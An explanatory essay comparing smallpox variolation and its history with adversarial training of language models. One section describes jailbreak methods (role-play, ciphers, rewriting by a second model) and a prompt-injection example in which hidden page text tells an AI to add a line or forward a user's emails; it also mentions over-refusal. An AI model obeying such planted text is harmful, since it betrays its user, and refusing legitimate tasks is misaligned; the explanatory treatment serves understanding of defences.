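# Variolation and adversarial training: does exposing a model to attacks give lasting robustness?

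## What was variolation, and what does it mean to expose a model to attacks?

Variolation was the deliberate infection of a healthy person with material from smallpox sores. The resulting illness was usually milder than smallpox caught naturally, and people who recovered had lasting protection. Eighteenth-century writers called the practice inoculation or engrafting. The later term variolation, from variola, the medical name for smallpox, distinguishes it from vaccination, which uses a different and much safer virus.

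In adversarial training, developers of AI language models collect or invent inputs meant to make a model misbehave, then train the model on them so that it responds properly to similar inputs in use. Comparing this with variolation raises the question of whether the model's resistance lasts, as protection after smallpox did, or whether it fades or attackers find a way around it.

### The operation

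Smallpox spread mostly through the air, covered the skin with pustules (blisters full of pus), and left many survivors scarred or blind. But survivors seldom caught it twice, and variolation was an attempt to get the same protection with less harm. The practitioner looked for a donor with a mild case, waited for the pustules to ripen, and took some of the fluid or, later in the illness, the scabs.

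*The prevention and eradication of smallpox* (Weiss and Esparza, 2015) reprints a letter of April 1717 in which Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, the wife of the British ambassador to the Ottoman court, described the next step. Families gathered in September, when the heat had passed. An old woman arrived with a nutshell full of smallpox matter, scratched open a vein with a large needle, put in as much as fit on the needle's head, and bound a piece of hollow shell over the wound. She did this in four or five places. In North Africa the cut was on the back of the hand. A commentary in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of medical testing, quotes the ambassador of Tripoli, whose father took his eight children to the house of a girl with smallpox and had them variolated on the same day.

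The illness caused by variolation followed a rough timetable. In *Mr. Maitland's Account of Inoculating the Small Pox* (1722), Charles Maitland recorded its course in Montagu's son, whom he helped to variolate near Constantinople. Red spots came and went from about the third day. In the night between the seventh and eighth days, the boy was hot and thirsty for a few hours, and then more than a hundred pustules came out. They crusted within days and fell off without leaving a mark. Maitland attributed the mildness of the illness to the small amount of matter put into the skin.

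He was writing to win converts, and his own cases vary more than his general remarks suggest. One small girl had about twenty pustules, while another had more than two thousand but never spent a day in bed. He gave two brothers the same matter together. The younger was barely ill, but the elder was very ill, which his surgeon blamed on cheese, fat pudding and cold boiled beef. Sometimes the operation seemed to have no effect, and the usual advice was to repeat it. Maitland variolated six condemned prisoners at Newgate in London in August 1721, and after three days the cuts were hardly inflamed. He suspected that the matter had weakened because he had kept it for fifteen or sixteen hours, so he repeated the operation on five of them with fresh matter.

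A variolated person had real smallpox and could pass it on. That autumn, six servants in a house near Hertford caught ordinary smallpox after hugging and carrying a child whom Maitland had variolated. He admitted he had not foreseen this. Weiss and Esparza consider the source of that outbreak debatable because an epidemic was under way. But the child's mother certified that the servants had been in contact with no other infected household, and an infant breastfed by a woman who was caring for two variolated sons also fell ill. Isolation became part of the routine. According to Krylova and Earn (2020), in *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries*, English patients before 1762 were typically purged, bled and kept on a restricted diet for four to six weeks before the operation, then spent two or more weeks in a purpose-built inoculation house.

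Guan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Variolation Techniques, Medical Explanations, and Dissemination in Late Imperial China*, found several methods of variolation in Chinese medical texts, most of them through the nose. In the one that official works recommended, the practitioner ground scabs to powder, formed the powder into a pellet with water and clean cotton, and placed it in one nostril. Others blew the dry powder in through a silver or bamboo tube, or used a cotton plug soaked in fluid from a pustule. The oldest method was to dress a child in a patient's clothes. One regional school used scabs only from people who had been variolated, and preferred material that had passed through more than seven of them in succession, because practitioners found that it caused a milder illness. Guan and colleagues caution that the texts document no measured change in the material's virulence, so the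 texts do not establish that this was an early form of the weakened vaccine.

### How it reached London and Boston, and what replaced it

The origin of variolation is still disputed. Guan and colleagues argue that it began in China, where they date its use to 1572 at the latest and possibly a century earlier. The James Lind Library commentary accepts written Chinese accounts from the mid-1500s but doubts that the skin method grew out of the nasal one. The Indian and Ottoman techniques both used a needle and were closely alike, and the commentary suggests that they share an origin, perhaps Arab. Neither case is conclusive, because people seem to have practised variolation for generations in places where nobody wrote about it.

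The route to Britain and its colonies is much clearer. Two letters describing the Chinese method reached the Royal Society, London's scientific academy, in 1700, but had little effect. In 1714 the Society published an account of the needle method by Emanuel Timonius, a physician in Constantinople. Cotton Mather, a minister in Boston, read it. He had already heard of the operation from Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave. When Mather asked him whether he had ever had smallpox, Onesimus answered both yes and no, and showed him the scar from the operation.

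The smallpox epidemic of 1721 turned variolation from a curiosity into a practice. That April Montagu, back in London, had Maitland variolate her young daughter, and physicians came to watch the child's progress. The Newgate trial followed in August, with a pardon promised to the prisoners who took part. A seventh prisoner received the Chinese method instead. Education About Asia's *Variolation to Vaccine* reports that she had an immediate violent headache and a harder recovery, and that nobody repeated the experiment. In Boston, where smallpox had also broken out, Mather persuaded the doctor Zabdiel Boylston to begin variolating amid fierce controversy.

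English surgeons then made the operation worse by replacing the needle prick with deep cuts, meant to let out bad humours, and adding weeks of bleeding and purging. In the 1760s Robert Sutton and his sons went back to light incisions and shortened the preparation, which made variolation cheap enough to inoculate whole villages at once. In *Smallpox inoculation*, the medical historian Arthur Boylston (2017) describes one of these mass sessions in Gloucestershire, where several farmers unexpectedly failed to react, although they had never had smallpox. They had all had cowpox, a mild disease caught from cattle. The surgeon told his local medical society, whose members included the brothers then training the young Edward Jenner.

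On 14 May 1796 Jenner put matter from a cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. Six weeks later he variolated Phipps, who did not develop smallpox. This is cross-protection, in which exposure to one pathogen protects against a related one. The new procedure, later called vaccination, used the same technique as variolation but with cowpox matter instead of smallpox matter, so it did not give the patient smallpox or spread it to the household. Parliament banned variolation in 1840, but it continued in parts of Africa and the Indian subcontinent into the 1970s, until shortly before vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox.

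### What a language model is, and how people attack it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It receives the text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The program selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights.

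A developer trains a model by running it on enormous quantities of text, measuring how badly it predicts each next token, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Part of fine-tuning relies on people's ratings of the model's answers. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that these ratings vary and contain mistakes, so the line between what a model will and will not do is somewhat blurred.

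A jailbreak is an input that gets a model across that line, to give help it was trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, put the definition formally. Take a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to disguise it:

$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j).$$

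The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automated, finds that the response $R$ fulfils the original request $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge compares $R$ with the original request, not the disguised version, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. $T$ can be almost anything. Attackers have wrapped requests in role-play, encoded them in a cipher, spread them over a long, innocent-looking conversation, or used a second language model to rewrite them until one works.

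In prompt injection, the attacker targets someone else who is using the model, by planting an instruction in material the model will read for that person. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's owner has added a line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to finish with a fact about penguins. If the summary ends with one, the injection has worked. This can happen because the model receives the woman's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. That instruction is harmless, but an assistant that can also send email might obey a hidden line telling it to forward her messages. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) makes the general point that attackers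 can construct inputs that produce results of their own choosing. Some writers use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input that gets past a safeguard.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what he wants. These two shares can differ greatly. If a tester disguises 100 harmful requests in ten ways each and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 3 per cent. But if those 30 successes fall on 25 different requests, an attacker who gets ten tries at each request succeeds on 25 per cent of them. Xu and colleagues add that the rate alone doesn't show whether an attack works again on a second run, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. Robustness, meaning correct behaviour under attack, is therefore relative to a stated set of attacks.

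How hard the attacker tries matters as well. Some attackers can only send prompts and read replies, but they can learn from a refusal, reword the prompt and try again. Others have a copy of the model's weights and can calculate which change of wording would make a forbidden answer more likely. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to get past a particular defence. For example, if a developer has trained a model to recognise harmful requests disguised as role-play, an adaptive attacker looks for a disguise that the training didn't cover.

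### Testing a model and training it

Red teaming means attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. It produces a list of attacks that worked, and by itself it does nothing else. The weights do not change when a model is in use, however many people attack it, and they are the same after the red team's last attempt as before its first. (Some assistants save notes on earlier conversations, but they feed those notes back in as text and leave the weights alone.)

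Variolation could test whether someone was immune to smallpox and protect them if they were not. Richard Evans, one of the six prisoners at Newgate, had caught smallpox in jail the year before, and his cuts dried up, which showed that he was already protected. If he had not been, the cuts would have infected him and probably protected him from then on. An attack on a model reveals a weakness without fixing it.

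The list changes nothing until the developer acts on it, which can be done in several ways. Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they are applied. A developer can screen prompts before they reach the model, add safety instructions to the text that precedes every conversation, influence which tokens the model chooses as it writes, or check the answer before the user sees it. None of these requires changing the weights. Adversarial training does change them, because it is a form of fine-tuning. The developer pairs attacks with the responses the model should have given, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. This training can go too far and cause over-refusal, where the model refuses or abandons legitimate tasks because they resemble attacks.

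In practice developers combine these measures, with safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that if one fails, others may still work. The International AI Safety Report (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It is sensible engineering, but it makes the effect of exposure harder to isolate. A product may resist attacks better than it did last year because the model's weights changed or because developers placed a filter in front of it, and only a change in the weights is relevant to whether exposure made the model itself robust.

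### Waning and escape

Protection can be lost through waning or escape. Waning is the loss of protection against a pathogen that has stayed the same. It happens when the body's immune memory, the long-lived cells and antibodies that let it respond faster to a known pathogen, weakens. Krylova and Earn list waning among the difficulties of early vaccination, and it is why people needed vaccinating again from time to time. Escape is the loss of protection because the pathogen has changed. For example, antibodies from one winter's influenza infection may bind poorly to the next winter's virus.

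Waning and escape can both happen with models, but a model's robustness does not wane with time alone, because weights do not decay. An unchanged model will respond to the same attack next year as it does today, apart from randomness in how it selects tokens. Its robustness can wane if somebody trains it further, because new training changes the same weights that store what it learned before. The model may lose some of that earlier learning, which researchers call forgetting. Escape can happen without any change to the model if attackers come up with a new attack.

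A developer who has kept the old attacks can test whether the model has become less robust or attackers have changed their methods. Suppose a model withstood 950 of 1,000 recorded attacks in January, but by June users are breaking it every day. If it still withstands about 950 when the developer reruns the same 1,000, it is still robust to those attacks and attackers have switched to new ones, which is escape. If it withstands only 700, something on the developer's side has changed, most likely the weights or else one of the safeguards around them. A third possibility is easily mistaken for escape. The attack that works in June may have existed in January but not been among the 1,000, in which case the model never had protection against it and lacked cross-protection.

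Repeating the old exposure, as revaccination did, can be enough to counter waning. More training on January's attacks would do very little against escape, so the developer has to find out what the attackers are doing now.

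## How dangerous was variolation, and was the risk worth taking?

In 1724 James Jurin, a physician and mathematician who was secretary of the Royal Society, reduced the quarrel over variolation to whether it protected people from catching smallpox later and whether it was much less dangerous than catching the disease naturally. The first question could take decades to answer, because a second attack might come that much later. The second required counting deaths, which Jurin had begun doing in 1722 at the prompting of Thomas Nettleton, a doctor in Halifax, Yorkshire. According to Arthur Boylston's *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments* (2010), Nettleton's figures are the earliest known attempt to judge a medical treatment by numbers.

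### Counting the dead

Nettleton began to variolate in December 1721, during a smallpox epidemic he could not treat effectively. To learn what his patients would have risked without variolation, he surveyed households in towns across the north of England. In the past year, 3,405 people there had caught smallpox and 636 of them, almost one in five, had died. Sixty-one people in his district had undergone variolation, and none had died. He rightly warned Jurin that certainty would take many more observations. Even if the operation killed one patient in fifty, there would be about a 29 per cent chance of seeing no deaths among 61 patients.

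Jurin added 1,221 cases from two other places. This brought the total for natural smallpox, meaning smallpox caught by accident, to 856 deaths in 4,626 cases, compared with two deaths among 182 people variolated in Britain. He then advertised for more reports, and over 120 letters reached the Royal Society. He asked for every patient's name, age and address so that he could follow up doubtful cases. A commentary in the James Lind Library describes his other precautions. He attributed any death after variolation to the operation, even if the patient might already have caught smallpox from a neighbour. He also published the details of disputed deaths, with tables showing how the risk changed if they were left out. He compared only deaths, because doctors could disagree about how severe an illness had been.

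In Boston, the epidemic of 1721 infected 5,759 people, more than half the town, and killed 844. Zabdiel Boylston variolated 247 people, of whom six died. The James Lind Library counts 282 variolations recorded in Boston, also with six deaths. Later counts by John Gaspar Scheuchzer, who took over Jurin's project, and by Benjamin Franklin, who reported on another Boston outbreak, also showed a lower death rate from variolation than from natural smallpox. Edward Huth collected these counts in another commentary for the James Lind Library.

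| Place and period | Deaths from natural smallpox | Deaths after variolation |
|---|---|---|
| Northern England, 1722 (Nettleton) | 636 of 3,405 (18.7%) | 0 of 61 |
| Britain, first count (Jurin) | 856 of 4,626 (18.5%) | 2 of 182 (1.1%) |
| Boston, 1721–22 (Zabdiel Boylston) | 844 of 5,759 (14.7%) | 6 of 282 (2.1%) |
| Britain, totals to 1728 (Scheuchzer) | 3,008 of 18,229 (16.5%) | 17 of 845 (2.0%) |
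| Boston area, early 1750s, white patients (Franklin) | 452 of 5,059 (8.9%) | 23 of 1,974 (1.2%) |
| Boston area, early 1750s, Black patients (Franklin) | 62 of 485 (12.8%) | 7 of 139 (5.0%) |

These columns compare people who have smallpox with people who have been variolated. But a healthy person deciding whether to be variolated may die of something else before catching smallpox. To allow for this, Jurin used London's bills of mortality, the published lists of deaths by cause. Smallpox accounted for about one death in fourteen, but many of the other deaths were of babies who had never been exposed to it. He therefore excluded the causes of death that affected only children up to the age of two. That removed 39 per cent of all deaths, and smallpox accounted for almost 12 per cent of the rest. By this estimate, someone who had survived infancy had about a one in eight or nine chance of eventually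 dying of smallpox, compared with about a one in fifty chance of dying from variolation.

### Were the comparisons fair?

William Wagstaffe, physician to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, complained in 1722 that the inoculators had variolated almost only children, whose risk of dying from natural smallpox he put at only 1 per cent. Isaac Massey, the apothecary at Christ's Hospital, a London school, made the more damaging criticism that variolated patients were usually healthy and well looked after, while many of those who died of natural smallpox were poor or already ill, and the inoculators turned such people away. Massey thought that with equal care natural smallpox would kill no more than one patient in forty. If so, an operation that killed one in fifty was barely worth having, especially for someone who might never catch smallpox.

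Massey later supported his figure with cases from the school and from his private practice. But these patients were aged 5 to 18, so he had left out small children, who accounted for most smallpox deaths. Other local counts were also lower than Jurin's. Spadafora's *Mortality data, risk probability, and the psychology of assent* describes a 1733 dispute in Bury St Edmunds, where the young doctor David Hartley wanted to variolate everyone who had not had smallpox. Hartley supposed there were 3,000 such people, and expected variolation to kill 60 of them and natural smallpox to kill 500, a saving of 440 lives. His rival Martin Warren replied that smallpox in Bury had killed only 124 people out of 1,683. At that rate, variolation would save about 160 lives.

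Jurin's first estimates suggested that the choice of patients mattered somewhat. He put the risk of death at one in sixty in New England, where operators took people regardless of their health, and one in ninety-one in England, where they were more careful. But the English figure depended on two deaths, and by 1726 the death rate was 2.1 per cent in both places. Franklin's figures are a better reason to take Massey seriously. Variolation cut the risk of death by a factor of nearly eight among white patients but only two and a half among Black patients. The second ratio depends on just seven deaths after the operation, but the difference suggests that a patient's circumstances could change the result a good deal.

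Other errors made variolation look more dangerous than it was. During an epidemic, a few patients had surely caught smallpox before the operation, and Jurin counted their deaths as caused by variolation. Only assigning people to variolation at random could have settled the matter, and medicine did not adopt random assignment until the twentieth century. A healthy, well-nursed child probably gained less from variolation than the totals suggest, but differences in health and nursing would have to be enormous to produce a sevenfold gap by themselves.

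### Bernoulli's calculation

In 1760 Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician who had trained as a doctor, tried to work out how much longer people would live if smallpox no longer killed anyone. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) gives his memoir in English with a modern introduction. Bernoulli had a table of how many people were alive at each age, drawn up by the astronomer Edmond Halley from records in Breslau. But nobody had recorded how old smallpox patients were, so he had to calculate how many people of each age were still at risk.

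He assumed that anyone who had not had smallpox ran the same risk $q$ of catching it each year, whatever their age, and that it killed the same fraction $p$ of patients at every age. He also assumed that nobody caught it twice, since second attacks were too rare to affect the result. In modern notation, let $n(a)$ be the number of people from one generation still alive at age $a$, and $s(a)$ the number of them who are susceptible, meaning that they have never had smallpox. Let $\mu(a)$ be the death rate from everything else. Then

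$$\frac{ds}{da} = -(q+\mu)\,s, \qquad \frac{dn}{da} = -pq\,s - \mu\,n.$$

The susceptible group loses everyone who catches smallpox, whether they die or recover. The whole generation loses only those who die. Now take the share of survivors who are still susceptible, $x = s/n$. Its relative rate of change is that of $s$ minus that of $n$, and the unknown $\mu$ cancels:

$$\frac{dx}{da} = -q\,x\,(1-px).$$

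This looks awkward, but it becomes simple if we write it for $y = 1/x$:

$$\frac{dy}{da} = q\,(y-p).$$

So $y-p$ grows exponentially at rate $q$. Everyone is susceptible at birth, which means that $y$ starts at 1 and $y-p$ starts at $1-p$. Turning $y$ back into $x$ gives Bernoulli's result:

$$x(a) = \frac{1}{p+(1-p)\,e^{qa}}.$$

He set both $p$ and $q$ at one eighth. At age ten, $e^{qa}$ is $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.49, and the formula puts the share of survivors who have never had smallpox at 31 per cent. In his table, that is 208 of the 661 children still alive at ten, and the other 453 have survived the disease. He could also check his values against the bills of mortality, which attributed one in thirteen or fourteen of all deaths to smallpox. His values imply that of every 1,300 children born, smallpox kills about 98 before age 25, or one in thirteen.

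The next step was to remove smallpox. Consider the people whom other diseases would have left alive at age $a$. A share $e^{-qa}$ of them would have escaped smallpox so far, and a fraction $1-p$ of the rest would have survived it. The number alive with smallpox in the world, divided by the number alive without it, is therefore

$$1-p\,(1-e^{-qa}).$$

Halley's table has 565 people alive at age 25 out of 1,300 births. Bernoulli calculated that 644 would be alive without smallpox, so Halley's figure is about 0.88 of Bernoulli's. Without smallpox, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months.

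The gain is only three years and two months, despite how deadly smallpox was, because so many children died of other causes. Of the 1,300 newborns in his table, 300 died in their first year, only 17 of them from smallpox. The gain in median lifespan is much larger. Half of the 1,300 died before their twelfth birthday, but without smallpox half would have lived to 24.

The figure of 29 years and 9 months leaves out deaths from the operation. If everyone underwent variolation at birth and 2 per cent died of it at once, life expectancy would still be about 29 years and 2 months. The gain would disappear only if the death rate reached a level between one in ten and one in nine. *Fire with Fire*, a chapter of *War Against Smallpox* (2020), reports that Bernoulli told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that princes should promote variolation even if it killed one in nine, which is well above the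 death rate among the early operators' patients.

### D'Alembert's objection

Another mathematician, Jean le Rond d'Alembert, answered Bernoulli before the same Academy in November 1760. He doubted the data and thought it contrary to all experience that smallpox was equally dangerous at every age. His main objection would have applied even with perfect data. The danger of variolation was immediate, while that of natural smallpox was spread over the rest of a person's life, and he denied that anyone could settle the choice by averaging the two into a single number of years.

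Bernoulli's values imply that a person who has never had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it in the coming year, and about a 1 in 770 chance in the coming month. Suppose that variolation kills one patient in 200. It is then almost four times as dangerous as waiting a month, but only about a third as dangerous as waiting a year. The risks are equal at about four months. A young man with a family to support this winter might reasonably care more about the next few months than about his sixties. D'Alembert thought that perhaps no two people would put the same value on distant years of life.

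He also distinguished the state's interest from the citizen's. If an operation killed one person in five and let everyone else live in good health to a hundred, average life expectancy would rise sharply, and a government that regarded its citizens as interchangeable might approve. Each citizen could still refuse a one-in-five chance of dying that week. Parents had a further difficulty, because they would be accepting the immediate risk on behalf of a child.

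This is a sound objection to using life expectancy as the only test, but a weaker reason for refusing variolation. Someone who compares the risks over only the coming month will put the operation off, and a month later will have the same reason to put it off again. If he does this for years, he ends up taking the larger risk, although each delay looked sensible. D'Alembert himself told Voltaire that he had proved only that variolation's supporters had argued for it badly, not that variolation was bad. His objection also grew weaker as the immediate risk of the operation fell, which it was already doing.

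### Lighter cuts

In 1755 the Smallpox Hospital in London reported one death in 593 variolations. The next year a surgeon at Wotton-under-Edge in Gloucestershire variolated 336 of the town's poor, and two of them died. Both death rates were far lower than Jurin's one in fifty, and came before the lighter method that Robert Sutton and his sons made famous.

Robert Dimsdale's *Mixed Blessing* describes what Sutton changed besides the depth of the cut. Earlier surgeons had commonly enclosed lint soaked in smallpox matter in the wound and kept the patient warm. Sutton used fresh matter and sent his patients out into the cool air. He worked on the method from 1755 to 1763, perhaps because his eldest son had become badly ill after a neighbour variolated him. He aimed to produce few pustules, since patients with few were in less danger, but he did not always succeed. One operator counted the pustules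 on 188 patients. More than half had fewer than thirty, but a fifth had over a hundred, and one had a thousand.

Sutton's son Daniel turned the method into a large business. In 1764 he stopped an outbreak at Maldon in Essex by variolating 487 people in one day. The family sold secret medicines to go with the operation, licensed other practitioners to use their system, and employed a clergyman who published praise of it. Their registers reportedly recorded 55,000 variolations between 1760 and 1767, with six deaths, or about one in 9,000.

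The Suttons kept these registers themselves and had good reason to make them look good. A patient who went home and died a few weeks later might never have appeared in them. But the results also impressed people the Suttons did not pay. John Pringle, a physician whose medical judgement George III trusted, questioned Daniel Sutton closely and had reservations about parts of the method but not about the results. Even if the registers missed nine deaths out of ten, the true rate would have been about one in 900. The immediate danger that d'Alembert described had become very small for an individual patient.

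### The danger to everyone else

Variolation also put people around the patient at risk, as Maitland had learned near Hertford in 1721. A patient with many pustules was more likely to infect others, but Robert Dimsdale notes that even a patient with none could. Anyone infected this way had natural smallpox, with all its usual danger.

The most notorious case comes from London in 1796. The physician Robert Willan recorded that a child was variolated in a small court where the parents kept a shop. Seventeen people caught smallpox from the child, and eight died. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, an 1811 letter to a medical journal signed "Reprehensor", retold the case to answer a writer who doubted that variolated patients were infectious.

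Suppose that each variolation spared the patient an 11 per cent risk of eventually dying of smallpox, which is Jurin's 12 per cent minus the danger of the operation. Seventy variolations would then save about eight lives, and one outbreak like Willan's in every seventy would cancel that gain. This calculation overstates the harm, because many of the victims would have caught smallpox later anyway, and very few people in London avoided it for life. Eriksen (2013), in *Cure or Protection*, argues that for most of the century people saw variolation as the safest way through a disease they could not escape, and did not think of eradicating it. For someone who believed that, infecting a neighbour only made the neighbour ill sooner, but in a small town that went many years without smallpox, it could kill people who would never have caught it.

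Bernoulli's model leaves all of this out. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, point out that it assumes the yearly risk of infection never changes. But variolation changed that risk. Each patient was an added source of infection for a few weeks, then became immune and could no longer catch or spread the disease. Whether this helped or harmed the neighbours depended on how many of them were still susceptible during those weeks.

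Some doctors favoured general inoculation, in which a whole village underwent the operation together and stayed at home until everyone had recovered, so that there was nobody left to infect. This was much harder in cities. In 1775 the London physician John Coakley Lettsom founded a society to variolate the poor in their own homes. Thomas Dimsdale, who had variolated Catherine the Great of Russia, attacked the scheme because patients would carry smallpox into crowded alleys and courts. Lettsom's dispensary closed within a few years. In France, after a long inquiry, the authorities allowed variolation but kept it out of towns. Doctors in Salisbury reached a compromise in 1752. They variolated more than 400 people during an epidemic, and all but one of the doctors agreed to stop when it began to subside, for fear of starting it again.

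### Did variolation raise the total number of deaths?

William Douglass, a Boston physician, had already made this accusation in 1722. He compared Boston's 1721 epidemic with its previous one, nineteen years earlier, which had spread slowly over ten or twelve months and killed fewer than 400 people, never more than about eighty in a month. In 1721 more than 400 died in October alone. Douglass blamed the variolations, which had begun in June. Reprehensor adopted his argument in a second letter of 1811, *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, and added that the operators had at first told people their patients were not infectious, so nobody avoided them.

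Variolation probably did make the epidemic worse, but we can't tell by how much from Douglass's comparison. Smallpox had arrived in April, two months before the first variolation. After nineteen years without an epidemic, a generation of young people had no immunity, which is enough by itself to make smallpox spread fast. Only 282 people were variolated, about a twentieth of the number who caught smallpox naturally. Some of them may have carried it into streets it had not yet reached, but nobody traced the infections.

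The evidence from London is also hard to interpret. *Fire with Fire* notes that smallpox deaths there rose from the 1760s, in number and as a share of all deaths, as variolation became common. The reformer Jonas Hanway observed that smallpox accounted for a larger share of deaths in London than in Paris, where the authorities restricted variolation, and suspected that careless patients were to blame. Reprehensor cited a similar comparison by John Haygarth, a Chester physician who supported variolation but found that smallpox killed a larger share of people in towns that practised it.

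Such comparisons have two weaknesses. The share of deaths due to smallpox rises when other diseases kill fewer people, even if smallpox kills no more than before. London also attracted many young people from the countryside who had never had smallpox, and a rise in their numbers would have increased smallpox deaths with or without variolation. Careless variolation may have killed more people in London than it saved, and villages that variolated everyone at once may have benefited greatly, but the surviving totals are too crude to confirm either.

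### Vaccination and the ban

The argument changed once vaccination became an alternative. George Pearson, in *On the Progress of the Variolæ Vaccinæ* (1799), estimated that variolation killed one patient in 200 and vaccination about one in 2,000. Neither figure is very firm. Pearson was an early promoter of vaccination, and his death rate for variolation is some 45 times higher than the Suttons' record. His figure for vaccination seems to come from a single death among roughly 2,000 people, so the true rate could have been several times higher or lower. If the Suttons' registers were accurate, variolation by them was safer than vaccination at the rate Pearson gave.

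But vaccination was the better choice even if it was no safer for the patient, because it did not spread smallpox. A vaccinated child in Willan's court would not have infected anyone with it. Doctors no longer had to isolate their patients or persuade a whole village to have the operation on the same day, and they could work in the crowded parts of London where variolation had been most dangerous to the neighbours. By 1811 the governors of the Smallpox Hospital, which had variolated Londoners for more than half a century, had forbidden indiscriminate variolation. Other practitioners still advertised free variolation to the poor, and Reprehensor suspected that they made their money by selling the medicines that went with it.

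Parliament banned variolation with the Vaccination Act of 1840, which set a penalty of up to a month in prison and provided free vaccination.

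## How long did protection against smallpox last, and why?

Practitioners of variolation generally believed that it protected for life, but nobody followed a large group of variolated people into old age to count how many caught smallpox. Jurin's figures covered deaths, and the evidence on later attacks consists mostly of doctors' recollections of patients whose protection had failed.

### Smallpox after variolation

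In 1802 a House of Commons committee considered Edward Jenner's petition for a reward for introducing vaccination, and asked doctors how vaccination compared with variolation. The committee asked John Coakley Lettsom, who had organised the variolation of London's poor in the 1770s but now preferred vaccination, whether he had ever known a variolated patient to catch smallpox afterwards. He answered that two of his relatives had caught natural smallpox after variolation by the Suttons' method, and that one had died. Within the past year he had also treated two children from different families for severe smallpox, and their parents assured him that both had been variolated a year or two earlier.

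Nearly all the witnesses favoured vaccination. Its opponents were collecting cases of smallpox in vaccinated people, so Jenner's supporters had a reason to point out that variolation failed too. Lettsom gave no total from which to calculate a failure rate. The Suttons alone claimed 55,000 variolations by 1767, and if only one in a thousand had failed, there would still have been 55 failures to report.

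Some failures happened because the operator had used bad material. Gilbert Blane, a naval physician, thought that most failures of vaccination came from taking matter from the pustule too late, and told the committee that the same could happen in variolation. The surgeon John Ring had seen smallpox matter inflame the arm without producing a pustule. Another surgeon, John Addington, had seen many cases of "spurious" smallpox, which presumably looked like the disease but gave no protection against it.

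William Forbes's *Cases of Vaccine and Variolous Inoculation* (1805) describes cases that are harder to explain. Three children had developed such perfect pustules on their arms after variolation that several doctors pronounced them safe. But none of the children had run a fever, so the doctors variolated them again. Two developed only another sore on the arm. The third fell ill and came out in smallpox, and so did a child in another family after the same treatment. Some of these children had infected other people after the first variolation, so the material in their arms had certainly been live smallpox.

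Forbes concluded that the virus had acted only on the arm and had not changed the child's constitution. He thought the child had never been protected, not that the protection had worn off. This was why operators took fever as the sign of success. *Orthopoxvirus Zoonoses* (Gieryńska, Szulc-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023), a review of smallpox and related viruses, notes that high fever accompanied the spread of the virus through the blood, so operators could tell from a fever that the infection had gone beyond the skin.

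The fever was a useful sign because an operator could record it before anyone knew whether the patient would later catch smallpox. Without such a record, defenders of variolation could explain away every failure by saying that the operation had not taken. But a patient who had no fever could still be protected, since two of Forbes's three children resisted the second operation. Vaccination also protects people, though it usually causes only a local sore. Even today, that sore can be misleading. *The Future of Smallpox Vaccination* (Slifka, 2005) reports rare cases in which revaccination raised a blister without any measurable rise in the person's immune response.

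Lettsom's two young patients fell ill so soon after variolation that the operation had probably never taken effect. He did not say how long his relatives had stayed healthy or whether they had run a fever, so their protection may have waned.

A few people apparently had smallpox more than once. Theodore Bell's *Small Pox* (1851) lists cases that Jenner knew of. One woman reportedly had it five times. A child in Plymouth was vaccinated, caught smallpox from variolation three years later, and caught it again naturally some years after that. A nurse who believed she had had smallpox in infancy looked after smallpox patients for forty years, then caught it from a friend and died. She may have been wrong about the first infection. Doctors could also mistake other eruptions, such as chickenpox, for smallpox, so some of these supposed second attacks were probably first attacks.

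Repeated exposure to smallpox could make protection look longer-lasting than it was. Costantino, Trent and colleagues (2020), in *Serological Immunity to Smallpox in New South Wales, Australia*, point out that vaccinated people could catch smallpox without symptoms, which may have renewed their immunity. The same could have happened after variolation. A Londoner variolated at five and still healthy at seventy had probably been exposed to the virus many times.

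Jenner partly avoided this problem when he tested the protection that cowpox gave. He variolated people who had caught cowpox long before, to see whether they would develop smallpox. According to Slifka, several resisted it completely 25 to 38 years after cowpox, and one after 53 years. Jenner said that some of these people came from country districts where smallpox was not constantly present, so silent infections were less likely to have renewed their protection. He chose only a handful of people, so his results show that protection could last half a century but not how often it did.

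### How the body remembers

Forbes inferred from a fever that the constitution had changed. That change takes place largely in two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells. The body makes an enormous variety of these cells before it meets any particular germ. Each cell carries receptors of one shape, assembled largely at random, and responds only to a molecule that fits them, called an antigen. Before a first infection, very few cells have receptors that fit any part of the smallpox virus, so an effective response takes time to build.

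*Vaccinia Virus* (Hsu, Kim and Anandasabapathy, 2024) describes how that response begins after vaccination through scratched skin. Dendritic cells in the skin pick up pieces of the virus, travel to the nearest lymph node, and display the pieces on their surface. T cells whose receptors fit one of these pieces begin to divide. B cells that bind the virus also divide, with help from some of the T cells. The descendants of each original cell are called a clone. The infection thus selects and multiplies the few useful cells from a huge supply.

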